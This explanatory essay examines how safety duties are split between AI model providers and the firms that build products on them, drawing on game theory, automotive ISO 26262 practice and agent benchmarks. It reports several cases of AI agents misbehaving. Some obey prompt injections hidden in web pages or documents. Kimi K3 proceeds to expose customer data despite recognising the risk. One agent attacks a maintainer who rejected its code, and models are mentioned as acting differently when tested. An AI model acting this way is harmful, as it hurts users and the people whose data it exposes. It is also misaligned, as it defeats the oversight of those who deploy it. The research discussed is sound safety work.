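It is hard to say how much harm modified models have caused. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases, possibly because it is difficult to prove that a modification caused a particular harm. Reports of misuse rarely mention whether anyone had altered the model.

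The proposal leaves most of the responsibility with model providers. They would have to consider how others might modify a model and add safeguards where feasible. For closed models, this could include monitoring fine-tuning and withdrawing access from customers who misuse it. Many of these measures would be impractical for open-weight models. A provider that feared punishment for its customers' changes might also forbid useful changes.

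Williams and colleagues therefore expect that a small group of downstream developers may eventually need duties of their own. These would be firms that modify an already regulated model and either knowingly change its safeguards significantly or have other reasons to think they have made it unacceptably dangerous. They would have to register with an authority and show that the risk was acceptable. A scribe company that weakened a safeguard by accident would probably be exempt, even though the experiment with harmless data suggests that such accidents could be common.

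### Failures that begin with the integrator

The main objection to this view is that many failures become possible only when an integrator connects the model to other systems. For example, a model can delete a patient's record only if an integrator gives it access to the records system, and the integrator decides how much access to give.

*Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a security specialist at a software company, makes this point. Its examples come from OWASP, a security organisation whose list of threats to AI agents includes attackers redirecting an agent towards their own goals and agents misusing their tools or permissions. The model plays a part in each of these failures, but they happen only when it has real data and permissions. The essay compares this to cloud computing, where the provider secures its data centres and the customer secures whatever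 it puts there.

In 2025 security researchers found that Comet, a Perplexity web browser that carries out tasks for its user, could treat text on a malicious web page as a command, an attack known as prompt injection. They also found that a specially written link could extract data from services the user had connected. The damage from such attacks depends heavily on what the browser can access and whether it asks the user before acting.

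Firms that deploy models do work on these problems. HubSpot, which sells business software, offers agents that run only on OpenAI models. It mostly limits them to internal databases and company tools, and by default requires a person's approval before they act. It also added a protective layer around the model and hired a security firm to try to break in. Perplexity has published research on defending browsers against prompt injection. Of the 30 agents in the index, 18 had a programme for outsiders to report security flaws, although that count includes agents from the model providers.

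This suggests that integrators make some effort, but it is weaker evidence that they make enough. HubSpot published neither the method nor the results of its security test. The essay cites a survey in which about 77% of organisations said they were working on AI governance, but roughly half of the people doing that work were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance roles. The essay also defends the importance of the field its author works in. Still, the basic point holds however well integrators do the job, because nobody else can decide which permissions a particular product needs.

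A defender of the core vendor can reply that prompt injection exploits a weakness in the model as well as careless product design, because the model fails to separate its user's instructions from other text it reads. Anthropic trains Claude to recognise and refuse malicious instructions, and that training can benefit every company that builds on Claude, whereas a fix to Comet protects only Comet's users. The provider may also see an attack on one customer in time to protect the rest. The essay concedes that model developers are mostly the only firms that can see attacks across customers, though not when customers reach the model through a cloud service such as Amazon's Bedrock. Providers also lack this view of downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

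The reply holds for weaknesses that many products share, but the integrator still has a lot to do. If a model resists 99% of hidden commands and an agent built on it meets 10,000 a year, about 100 would still get through. Most of those may do little harm if the agent can only draft notes for a doctor to read. If it can also send email and open every patient's record, just one could be a disaster, and the model provider may not even know that the agent has that access.

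## The view that each firm leaves safety to the other

When two firms can each make a product safer, they may together provide less protection than one firm would have provided alone. In the earlier example, a firm that would bear only half the cost of a recall had no reason to pay for the $2 million test programme, even though the tests would have saved the two firms money overall.

Economists call this moral hazard in teams. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears part of the consequences. The classic analysis is Holmstrom (1982), *Moral Hazard in Teams*. Border's (2004) notes on that article, also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, describe a team whose members each choose how hard to work and can see what the team earns but not how hard the others worked.

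Changing how the firms split the money doesn't solve the problem. A firm makes the effort that is best for both firms together only if it keeps every extra dollar its effort brings in, and two firms can't both keep the same dollar. Moving from an equal split to 80–20 gives one firm a stronger reason to work and the other a weaker one. A fixed split of recall costs between a carmaker and its supplier fails for the same reason.

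Holmstrom's remedy requires an outsider who can run an incentive scheme in which the members may together receive less than they produced. For example, a buyer could pay the two firms in full if the product meets a safety target and pay them nothing if it doesn't. A firm that saved a little by spending less on safety would then lose its whole share. But Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, points out that such a scheme does not generally produce the ideal effort when members dislike risk. A small application company probably dislikes risk a great deal, since one missed target could bankrupt it.

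### Two firms that act in turn

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) apply this reasoning to AI with a mathematical model in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*. Unlike in the team problem, the firms in their model act one after the other, and a regulator can set a safety floor, a minimum level of safety, for either firm or both. (Laufer also wrote the Fast Company Middle East article about the tool that drafts clinical notes.)

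The game runs as follows.

1. The regulator announces the floors.
2. The core vendor decides whether to take part and, if so, how much performance and safety to build into the technology.
3. The integrator sees the result and decides whether to take part and how much to add.
4. The product earns revenue, which the firms share in a set proportion.

If either firm stays out, both get nothing. Performance is how well the product does its job, such as summarising a consultation accurately, and safety reflects both firms' safety effort. Laufer and his co-authors compare the core vendor's work to a base camp on a mountain, from which each integrator climbs further.

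An earlier version of the paper, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), includes a simpler game with safety alone, which is easy to work through by hand. Let a be the safety level that the core vendor reaches and b the level of the finished product. Revenue equals b, because buyers pay more for a safer product. Each firm's cost is the square of the distance it climbs, so every further step costs more than the last. With an equal split, the payoffs are:

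- Core vendor: b/2 − a²
- Integrator: b/2 − (b − a)²

Suppose first that there is no rule. The integrator stops after adding 0.25, because another 0.01 of safety would cost it slightly more than 0.005 and its half of the extra revenue would be only 0.005. The core vendor makes the same calculation and also stops at 0.25. The finished product therefore has a safety level of 0.5, and each firm's payoff is 0.1875.

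A single company that owned both businesses would keep all the revenue, so it would raise each part of the work to 0.5, giving the product a safety level of 1. Dividing the work between two firms halves safety, even though neither firm is careless or lacks information.

Both firms invest too little in safety simply because each collects only half of the benefit. Neither is counting on the other yet, since the integrator would add 0.25 whatever the core vendor did, and the core vendor knows that. Free-riding appears in this model only after the regulator steps in.

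### How a rule can make the product less safe

Suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.49 and sets no requirement for the core vendor. The rule looks harmless because the product already reaches 0.5.

But the rule also lets the core vendor leave all the investment to the integrator. If the core vendor invests nothing, the integrator must raise safety from 0 to 0.49 by itself or leave the market. Complying costs the integrator 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, so it stays, for a payoff of 0.0049. The core vendor earns 0.245 without spending anything, up from 0.1875 before the rule. The integrator now contributes almost twice as much safety as before, at nearly four times the cost, and the product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

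The core vendor could not have done this without the rule, because an integrator that started from 0 would have stopped at 0.25, and the core vendor's half of the revenue would have been only 0.125. The rule guarantees that the integrator will do the work the core vendor leaves undone.

In this example, any floor on the integrator between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect. At the bottom of that range, the product loses almost a quarter of its safety. Below 0.375, the core vendor would lose too much revenue by withdrawing, so it continues as before. A floor of 0.5 would leave the product as safe as it was but shift all the safety work to the integrator.

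The damage also depends on how the firms split revenue. Laufer and his co-authors find that when the core vendor's share is low, the range of harmful floors is narrower and the possible loss of safety is smaller. If the vendor took only 10% of revenue in the example, floors between 0.475 and 0.5 would reduce safety, by at most 5%.

A regulator could easily set a standard in the harmful range by accident. Regulators often write existing good practice into law because doing so costs little and most firms won't object. In this model, a rule that holds integrators to roughly the safety level their products already achieve, and exempts core vendors, backfires.

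### Floors that hold both firms to an agreement

In the same example, suppose the regulator requires the core vendor to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product to reach 1. Both firms do exactly what the rules require. The product becomes twice as safe, and each firm's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

The firms can gain from a regulator limiting their choices because the integrator would break a voluntary agreement to invest at these levels. Once the core vendor had reached 0.5, the integrator could raise its payoff from 0.25 to 0.3125 by adding only 0.25. That would leave the core vendor with 0.125, less than it earns with no agreement. The core vendor can foresee this, so it never invests the extra amount. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to.

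The floors therefore work as a commitment device, which holds a party to a promise it would otherwise want to break. The core vendor can invest more because the law requires the integrator to do its part. Each firm in the example would pay up to 0.0625 to have such rules. Laufer and his co-authors suggest that this may help explain why some technology companies ask for regulation, although a large company may also like rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

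The two payoff formulas also give the outcome for other floors.

| Floors | Level the core vendor reaches | Safety of the product | Core vendor's payoff | Integrator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the integrator | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 1 for the integrator | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the core vendor | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
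| 0.5 for the core vendor, 1 for the integrator | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A safety floor on the core vendor alone can't lower total safety in this model, because the integrator still adds its usual 0.25. But the floor leaves the core vendor worse off than it would be with no rule, so the vendor would have good reason to lobby against it.

In the model, a demanding floor on the integrator alone makes the product as safe as floors on both firms do, so regulating only integrators need not fail. But the integrator would pay for nearly all of the safety investment, while the core vendor would contribute just enough to keep the integrator in business and take all of the profit. In practice, an integrator with no profit might leave the market after one unexpected cost, and then nobody would have the product.

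This outcome also depends on the order of moves. A floor of 1 on the finished product resembles Holmstrom's target for the whole team. If the firms worked at the same time, each would have reason to do its half, since it would earn nothing if the product fell short of the floor. When the core vendor goes first, it can do less than half and leave the integrator to choose between making up the rest and earning nothing.

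### Letting the firms renegotiate

All these figures are calculated with a fixed 50–50 revenue split, whatever rule the regulator sets. Real firms could negotiate a new split once they learned of the rule, which might undo the damage.

An appendix to the 2025 version of the paper tests this with the 0.49 floor. The firms know the rule and choose the revenue split that gives them the largest combined payoff. The core vendor's share rises to 351/400, or about 88%. With so little revenue left, the integrator can add only 0.245 before it starts losing money, so the core vendor must supply the other 0.245. Bargaining restores an even division of the safety work, but total safety still ends at 0.49.

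This deal gives the integrator a payoff of zero, so no integrator would be happy with it. If the firms instead choose a split that makes their payoffs equal, the core vendor takes about a quarter of the revenue and invests nothing, and each firm earns about 0.125. Safety is again 0.49. Laufer and colleagues report that simulations with several other ways of bargaining gave the same result.

In all of these versions, the firms can agree on how to divide the revenue, but they can't write a contract that requires a particular level of safety. A contract that required the core vendor to reach 0.5 and the integrator to reach 1 would have the same effect as the regulator's two floors, provided that a court could tell whether each firm had complied. Compliance may be hard to establish for a general-purpose model.

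### How far the result extends

The 2025 version proves that this result isn't specific to the example's numbers, at least in the safety-only game. Whenever costs rise with the square of effort and both firms get some of the revenue, some floor on the integrator will backfire. This happens because, if the floor is only slightly below the safety level the product would reach anyway, the core vendor loses very little revenue by letting safety fall to the floor, and it saves much or all of what it was spending.

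Laufer and colleagues extend the theorem to firms that invest in both safety and performance. Let p be the cost coefficient for a firm's performance work, s the coefficient for its safety work, and k a term for how the two kinds of work affect each other's cost. Let R be the revenue from a unit of performance and S the revenue from a unit of safety. Some floor on the integrator backfires if, for each firm,

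k < min(√(ps), pS/R, sR/S).

If k is negative, doing both kinds of work together is cheaper than doing them separately, and the condition always holds. If k is positive, each kind of work makes the other more expensive, as when Moonshot gave up part of its model's hacking ability, and the condition holds only if the conflict is not too severe. When the condition holds, both firms would invest in both safety and performance without any rule. This matters because a floor can't reduce investment in safety if neither firm would have made any.

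A matching theorem shows that if the two kinds of work don't affect each other's cost too strongly in either direction, both firms gain when the regulator sets floors slightly above what they already do. The integrator's floor rises by twice as much as the core vendor's, so each firm has to contribute equally to the improvement.

These theorems prove that harmful floors exist, but not that they are common or do much damage. Laufer and his co-authors also simulated 49,686 games with different floors and revenue splits. When the firms could bargain over the split, only a narrow set of floors reduced safety, and the reduction was modest. Floors that helped both firms were more common. The model is therefore a better argument for including core vendors in safety rules than for having no rules.

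### Where the model may not fit AI

The warning about weak floors assumes that buyers notice safety and pay for it, which gives the firms a reason to reach 0.5 without a rule. But the auditors of three AI scribes could not even get a version number for the products, so hospitals probably cannot judge their safety precisely. In the theorem, "weak" means weak compared with what the firms would do without a rule, and nobody knows what that is for most AI products. If they would do very little, a modest floor may already be well above the unregulated level, and a floor above that level cannot backfire.

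The model also treats safety as a single number, which implies that the integrator can replace whatever the core vendor leaves out. In practice, it can replace only some of it. A scribe company can filter out invented examination findings, but it can't remove hacking knowledge from an AI model it only accesses through an interface. If the core vendor stopped doing work that only it can do, the integrator would be unable to meet the floor, and the core vendor would lose its customer. A rule on integrators might then push the core vendor to do more. Free-riding seems most likely for safeguards that either firm could build, such as filters and general tests.

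Laufer and his co-authors also think that competition among providers could plausibly reduce backfiring. The theorems cover one core vendor and one integrator, but a scribe company that has to meet a floor could look for a provider whose model already has much of the required safety. Adding more integrators may not help. In one of their illustrations, a single provider serves healthcare, legal and financial companies that all face the same floor, and safety falls in all three fields. If only the healthcare companies faced a floor, the provider might be more reluctant to cut back, because its other customers would still notice the drop in safety.

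Neither firm in the model is liable when somebody gets hurt, so the only reasons to invest are revenue and the floors. A provider that expected to share the damages from a bad clinical note would have another reason to keep its safeguards. Laufer and his co-authors say their model is too abstract to help choose between liability and other kinds of regulation.

The order of moves fits some industries better than others. A model provider usually trains its model before most application companies have designed their products, and Google develops Android before handset makers adapt it. A carmaker tests a part at length before committing to it, so it can refuse one with too little safety built in, which the integrator in the model can't do. The core vendor should therefore find it harder to free-ride in cars than in AI, except perhaps where a carmaker depends on one supplier it can't quickly replace.

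### What engineers see as their job

The firms in the model leave safety work to each other because doing so is profitable. People in real companies may do the same without calculating the benefit, because they don't think of the work as theirs.

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, open-source projects and universities about responsible AI guidelines, which ask developers to consider how their systems might cause harm. The engineers often felt that considering such harms was outside their power, abilities or responsibility.

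Widder and Nafus connect this to modular work, in which engineers assemble a system from parts made by others. Engineers can use a part without understanding everything inside it, or make one without knowing where it will end up. This is very efficient, but it also makes it easy to treat harm as the responsibility of whoever comes before or after them in the chain. Some of the work also fell to lower-status staff. Widder and Nafus conclude that checklists that assume an engineer can see and control a whole system are a poor fit for this way of working. They would rather have engineers consider what they owe to others from their own place in the chain, including their suppliers and the people who use what they make.

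Twenty-seven interviews can show how people think about their work, but not how common that thinking is or how much it reduces safety effort. An engineer who says preventing harm is somebody else's job may be right if the company has a separate team for it. The interviews also predate most of today's AI agents. Still, the interviews suggest a cause of neglect that the economic model leaves out. A floor that makes safety profitable for a company won't achieve much if everyone there thinks the task belongs to a supplier or a customer.

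More recently, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) treated the same problem as one of accountability. Their paper, *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, lists dispersed responsibility among the harms that AI supply chains introduce. They base this on an analysis of the parties' roles and interests, with a healthcare example, and don't measure how often responsibility is dispersed.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, go further and argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try, unless the arrangement changes. They began with 15 research papers and re-analysed 27 interviews collected for a broader project. Thirteen interviewees had technical backgrounds, seven had legal ones, and seven had sociotechnical ones, such as research in responsible AI. One researcher coded all the transcripts, and the team settled disagreements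 by discussion. They identified 20 conditions that undermine accountability, including the spread of responsibility over many contributors.

Some practitioners didn't know about accountability standards or never dealt with them, a condition that came up only in the interviews. This fits what Widder and Nafus heard from engineers, since someone who has never encountered a standard is unlikely to ask which firm should satisfy it. But the interviewees were recruited through LinkedIn and personal contacts, so they may not be typical.

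Nguyen and colleagues then applied their list to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. They chose OpenClaw partly because of a public incident in which an agent attacked the maintainer of a software project after he rejected its contribution. The agent operated under a human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it, so nobody answered for the harm. A scribe company and a model provider are both named on a contract, so the incident is little evidence about them. It is also evidence about blame after the event, and firms can be hard to blame even when they have worked hard on prevention.

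### Whether anyone has measured free-riding

Nobody appears to have measured free-riding between real AI firms. Laufer and his co-authors present no data, only some comparisons from elsewhere. They say they turned to theory partly because there were few observable effects of AI safety regulation to study.

The closest example concerns Amazon's delivery contractors. Journalists have documented fatal crashes involving these firms, and strict financial and management policies that put pressure on them. Amazon denies liability and argues that the contractor is responsible. Laufer and his co-authors suggest that a company like Amazon may underinvest in safety because the legal duties fall on someone else. This is plausible, but the example doesn't show that Amazon would have spent more on safety if it had held those duties itself.

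Online services in the 1990s offer another comparison. Prodigy employed people to moderate what its users posted, and CompuServe did not. Courts held Prodigy liable for harmful posts because it moderated, and found CompuServe not liable. Congress then passed Section 230, partly out of concern that such rulings would discourage moderation. The episode is good evidence that badly placed responsibility can discourage effort. But Prodigy and CompuServe were competitors, not a supplier and its customer, so neither was leaving moderation to the other.

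Existing data on AI firms don't settle the matter either. Cen and colleagues mapped the industry from more than 13,000 public documents, classifying links such as supply, investment, ownership and partnership. Their map can show that a scribe company depends on a particular provider, but not how much either spends on safety. Most agents in the AI Agent Index had no published results from internal safety tests. Free-riding could explain this, but so could private testing.

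Evidence of some safety effort, such as HubSpot's added protections, doesn't refute the theory. The theory predicts that both firms in the unregulated game make some effort, but less than a single owner would, and that shortfall is much harder to observe.

A direct test would compare what a model provider spends on safeguards before and after a rule that applies only to its customers. This would be difficult even with access to the provider's accounts, because much safety work is part of ordinary development and the provider may sell the same model in every country, which may leave no unaffected version for comparison. A researcher would also have to distinguish free-riding from a sensible division of labour. If a provider stops running medical tests because scribe companies run better ones, its spending falls and patients may be safer. This would be harmful free-riding only if the scribe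 companies failed to replace the work the provider dropped, or could replace it only at a much higher cost.

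## Whether either firm can test the whole product

Splitting the testing makes sense only if the firms' tests together cover the whole product. Carmakers and their suppliers have a written procedure for this in ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. No governing body requires firms to follow the standard, according to Embedded Computing Design's *Managing functional safety in complex automotive supply chains* (2018), but an independent certificate helps a supplier defend itself if somebody blames its electronics for an injury.

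### How carmakers and suppliers divide the work

The carmaker usually begins with a hazard analysis, which identifies how a system could malfunction and how dangerous that would be. *A structured and systematic model-based development method for automotive systems* (Beckers, Côté and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates Ford's approach on an imaginary three-wheeled vehicle that leans into bends. Engineers rate each hazard on how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, and how well the driver could keep control. If the vehicle leaned without warning at speed, people could die. Driving at speed is common, but most drivers could probably keep control. Those ratings give a safety level of C on a scale from A to D, where D requires the greatest reduction in risk.

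The carmaker then sets a safety goal, in this case preventing unintended leaning, and breaks it down into technical requirements for each part. Suppliers build the parts and send back test results, which the carmaker collects into a safety case. Neither side could do all the testing alone. As Beckers and colleagues explain, only the carmaker can check how the whole vehicle behaves, while some tests need access to the inside of a part, which only its supplier has.

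The firms record who does what in a development interface agreement. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) requires the carmaker and its suppliers to "jointly comply" with the standard, from the first concept until the vehicle is scrapped, and the same rules apply between a supplier and its own suppliers. According to *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management*, by Frese, Hatebur and colleagues, the agreement states who writes each safety document, when the other firm sees it, and how closely that firm reviews it. A supplier can keep a sensitive document on its own premises and let the carmaker's engineers read it there. The carmaker also sends a team to assess the supplier's work, and the team can recommend rejecting the part.

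The standard lets the firms decide how to divide the work. Even the hazard analysis could go to a supplier, according to ResilTech, an Italian engineering consultancy. Suppliers may also discover new hazards during development, or find that a safety mechanism in the carmaker's plan doesn't work well enough, in which case the plan has to change.

### Parts made before anyone knows the car

Many suppliers design a part before they know which car will use it. Under ISO 26262, such a part is a "safety element out of context". Arteris, for example, sells circuit designs that other firms build into chips. One of its executives told an industry event in 2018 that Arteris doesn't know the safety goals of the final system, so it writes down its assumptions of use. These are conditions about the finished product that a supplier relies on when it calls its part safe.

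Driver-assistance chips contain several such designs, and the firm that assembles the chip needs a separate agreement with each supplier, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Distributed Development Of IP And SoC In Compliance With Automotive ISO 26262*. Off-the-shelf parts can be exempt from ISO's rules on customer-supplier agreements, but somebody still has to confirm that the supplier's assumptions hold in the actual car.

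A certificate can't replace that check. At the same event, a manager from the certification company TÜV SÜD warned that a customer can't tell from a certificate how thorough the assessment was. The assessors may have examined the product itself or only the supplier's procedures.

### An emergency-braking camera

Suppose one supplier makes a camera for emergency braking and another makes the brake controller. The figures below are invented, but the steps follow the standard.

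1. The carmaker identifies a hazard: the camera develops a fault, reports a pedestrian who isn't there, and the car brakes hard on a motorway with another car close behind.
2. It sets a safety goal, which is that a camera fault must not cause hard braking.
3. The camera checks itself for faults, but the check takes up to 0.1 seconds. The camera supplier therefore states an assumption of use: the brake controller will wait for at least 0.2 seconds of steady reports before it brakes hard.
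4. The carmaker checks the assumption by deliberately causing a camera fault in a test car and measuring what the brakes do.

Now suppose the assumption is false. The carmaker wanted the car to stop sooner, so the controller brakes after 0.05 seconds, which saves about four metres at 100 km/h. A faulty camera can now trigger hard braking before its self-check catches the fault. The camera and the controller still pass all of their own suppliers' tests, so only a test of the two together would reveal the problem.

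If the carmaker runs that test, it can slow the controller down, require a radar to confirm the pedestrian, or ask the camera supplier for a faster self-check. Otherwise, the problem may first appear while someone is driving the car on a motorway.

### A failure target that several firms share

Chips also fail at random, and ISO 26262 defines measures of how well a design copes with such failures. For ResilTech, applying them is an example of work that no firm can do alone. The tier-one supplier normally calculates them because it develops the hardware, but the carmaker is the natural firm to set the limit, which depends on the whole system. The chip maker has to explain how its chip fails, and a software company may have to show how many of those failures its programs catch.

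Suppose the carmaker allows ten undetected dangerous failures per billion hours. The chip suffers 1,000 dangerous failures in that time, and its built-in checks catch 90% of them, leaving 100. Another firm's software catches 90% of the rest, leaving ten, which just meets the limit. If the chip's checks actually catch only 80%, 20 failures remain, twice the limit. The supplier also needs to know the carmaker's safety goals, because those determine which failures are dangerous.

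These accounts come from engineers and companies that use the procedure or sell services for it. They describe how it should work but don't measure how many accidents it prevents. Still, it makes neglect harder to hide, because a missing test should show up as a missing document with a named firm responsible for it.

### What carries over to AI

A general-purpose model resembles a part made out of context, since the provider can't know every product that will use it. A provider with thousands of customers couldn't realistically negotiate a full interface agreement with each one, but it could publish its assumptions of use once for all of them. For example, it could state that it tested the model without giving it access to email, or that it assumes a person will review the output before anyone acts on it. It could also let its largest customers' engineers read sensitive documents on site,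 as carmakers do with outside engineers.

Such assumptions can be missing even from detailed safety work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that a Google DeepMind model cannot scheme, meaning pursue hidden goals against its developers' wishes. The reviewers could not tell whether the argument covered only the language model or also the tools, long-term memory and safeguards around it. If it covered only the model, anyone who added long-term memory would need new evidence.

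Adding up failure rates works much less well for AI models. Engineers can do it for hardware because a chip's failure rate is roughly the same in every car with similar conditions, but a model's refusal rate can change with the instructions it receives. In addition, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions but excludes "nominal performance", or how well a system does its job when nothing has broken. An AI scribe that invents an examination finding has usually not malfunctioned in this sense, because its hardware and software ran as designed.

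*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns against treating evidence about a model as evidence about the whole system. It covers AI that predicts how the surroundings will change, for instance to help a machine plan its movements. Even if developers showed that such a model forecasts pedestrians' positions accurately for three seconds, they would still have to show that the planning software uses the forecasts well, that the vehicle then avoids people, and that someone can intervene when it doesn't.

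### The same model in different products

Several recent experiments have measured how much a model's safety changes when somebody builds a product around it. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested four OpenAI models, each alone and inside five research agents, which are programs that give a model scientific tools and instructions. They made 50 plainly harmful chemistry requests, such as how to make a compound more toxic, three times each. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

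| Model | Alone | CACTUS | ChemToolAgent | Biomni | STELLA | DrugAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 4% | 20% | 24% | 2% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 8% | 8% | 14% | 4% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 8% | 28% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

Two percentage points represent a single request, so the small changes mean little. But nobody could have predicted from GPT-5.2's 2% that DrugAgent would raise it to 72% and STELLA would leave it unchanged. Greater capability doesn't explain the loss of safety either, because DrugAgent also cut GPT-5.2's score on difficult science questions from 62% to 28%, while STELLA raised it to 76%.

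The last row gives some support to the view that the core vendor provides safety, because GPT-6-Luna rarely gave a harmful answer in any of the five agents. But its rate of explicit refusals fell from 46% when the model ran alone to about 9% in DrugAgent, so some of its harmless answers may have been failed attempts to help. An attacker who kept rephrasing the request succeeded on 2% of requests with GPT-6-Luna alone and on 8% to 30% inside the agents. The experiment is limited because AI models judged whether the answers were harmful, and because Lee and colleagues don't know which features of the agents caused the changes.

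Instructions are one plausible cause. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in five coding agents, though not in every combination. It used 212 software tasks with a hidden or open danger, such as a request that would expose private data, and programs checked whether the harm had occurred. Each task also had a harmless version, so that a model couldn't look safe merely because it was unable to do the work.

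The Chinese model GLM-5.3 caused harm on 28.4% of the tasks when run in Mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent, and on 77.0% when run in OpenAI's Codex. It passed 96.2% of the matching harmless tasks in both. Other models' harm rates varied much less between agents. Kimi K3's, for example, stayed between 36.5% and 43.6% in all five.

Codex's instructions tell the model to "keep going until the query is completely resolved". In one run, Kimi K3 recognised that removing a login requirement would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but went ahead because it reasoned that its instructions didn't allow it to stop and ask. In another run with the same instructions, it stopped. These runs show how an integrator's wording can lead a model to proceed despite recognising a risk, although they don't prove that wording explains GLM-5.3's results. Feng and colleagues switched off Codex's approval requests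 and built-in protections, so ordinary users may face less risk.

An integrator can't rely on a ranking of models either. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) hid malicious instructions in the material that agents had to work with. The model GLM-5.2 carried out the attacker's aim in 12.6% of runs in the Nanobot agent, 23.8% in Hermes and 54.7% in OpenClaw. It was safer than a rival model, MiniMax M3, in Nanobot but less safe in the other two. An integrator that chose its model from tests in Nanobot could therefore make the wrong choice for a product built on OpenClaw.

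Even harmless data can make a model's answers less safe. Many products look up relevant documents and pass them to the model, as a scribe might do with a patient's earlier records. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), the open-weight model Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without such documents and 7.9% of the time with safe ones. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) discusses one possible reason, that safe documents lead a model to recall unsafe information from its training. Llama-3-8B is a small, old model, so current ones may react differently.

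The typical change may be smaller than these examples suggest. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 evaluations of six models, with an analysis plan published in advance. The tests covered bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). On average, two of three common ways to build an agent lowered safety scores by 0.8 points each. The third, which splits a question into pieces, lowered them by 7.3 points.

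The average combines large changes in opposite directions. Splitting questions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy test by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Some of this may be a measurement effect, because splitting often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question could alone change scores by about 5 to 20 points. Many products may therefore be about as safe as the model inside them, but a company can't know whether its own product is one of them without testing it.

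The same problem arises within a single firm. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to GPT-5.3 Instant through OpenAI's developer interface and through ChatGPT. Without web search, ChatGPT was slightly less accurate on both tests. With search, it was 3.8 points more accurate on one of them. The differences are small, but they show that tests through the developer interface don't exactly measure what ChatGPT's users get.

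People often have to judge an AI product by evidence about its model, because only four of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index had their own system cards.

### Why a model's ingredients can't be tested separately

A carmaker can remove a suspect camera, test it on a bench and fit another. Hopkins and colleagues compare parts like this to Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when joined. A fine-tuned model is closer to their other example, a blended soup, because different combinations of base model and training data could produce exactly the same behaviour.

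Suppose an AI scribe invents examination findings after telephone consultations. The model may have learned that clinical notes usually include an examination during its original training, or from the hospital notes used for fine-tuning, or the two may have reinforced each other. Testing the model before and after fine-tuning can help the scribe company find the cause, but the company can't remove one hospital's notes from the finished model the way it could remove a faulty part from a machine.

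The company's data may also overlap with the provider's. If some of the hospital notes were already in the base model's training data, the model could become overconfident about similar cases. The company would have no reason to look for this, because it can't see what the provider trained on.

Asking each firm to explain its own part may not solve the problem. Hopkins and colleagues studied a chain of models in which each firm explains how its inputs affect its output and the last firm combines the explanations. They proved that small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. Their experiments used small networks and artificial data, so the size of the error in real products is unknown. Even so, an integrator that builds its safety case from suppliers' explanations should expect some of them to be misleading.

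Some failures appear only when separate services interact. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh imagine an employee who tells a company's support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the situation as a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a response to the crisis. The employee's passing remark ends up in a formal report. Each component may have worked as its maker intended, but no maker could see the whole sequence. Open weights would let the chatbot's developer inspect the language model, but not the outside service that classified the situation as a crisis.

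### Testing from the outside

An integrator might reply that it doesn't need to see inside the model. A scribe company can run its product on a thousand recorded telephone consultations and count the invented findings, whatever caused them. Carmakers also rely on tests of the whole vehicle, and the experiments with coding agents detected harm by checking what the agents did to files and systems.

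This reply is strong, and only the integrator is well placed to do the work it describes. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) reports safety tests on two public-facing chatbots before their launch. The chatbots responded quite differently because of how their developers had set them up, and tests of a bare model would have missed this difference. The testing team later developed a testing platform for its whole organisation, so this kind of testing need not be prohibitively expensive.

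But outside tests are poor at finding rare failures. If a thousand telephone consultations produce no invented findings, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Over a million consultations a year, that would mean up to 3,000 false notes. The calculation also assumes that the test consultations resemble real ones, so it doesn't cover situations that nobody thought to include, and an attacker will look for those. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and the results may no longer hold once the provider updates the model.

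Neumann and Singh argue that outside tests, too, may show that something went wrong without showing why or whose component was responsible. The integrator can narrow down the cause by giving the same requests to the model alone, a comparison that Lee and colleagues recommend. If the model fails on its own, the weakness probably came from the provider. If only the finished product fails, the integrator has reason to examine its own instructions, tools and data first.

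That comparison doesn't always show which firm should act. When Kimi K3 identified the danger but continued because of Codex's instructions, the integrator could have fixed the problem by rewriting the instructions, or the provider could have done so by training the model to stop despite such instructions.

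## Who repairs a fault after the product is sold

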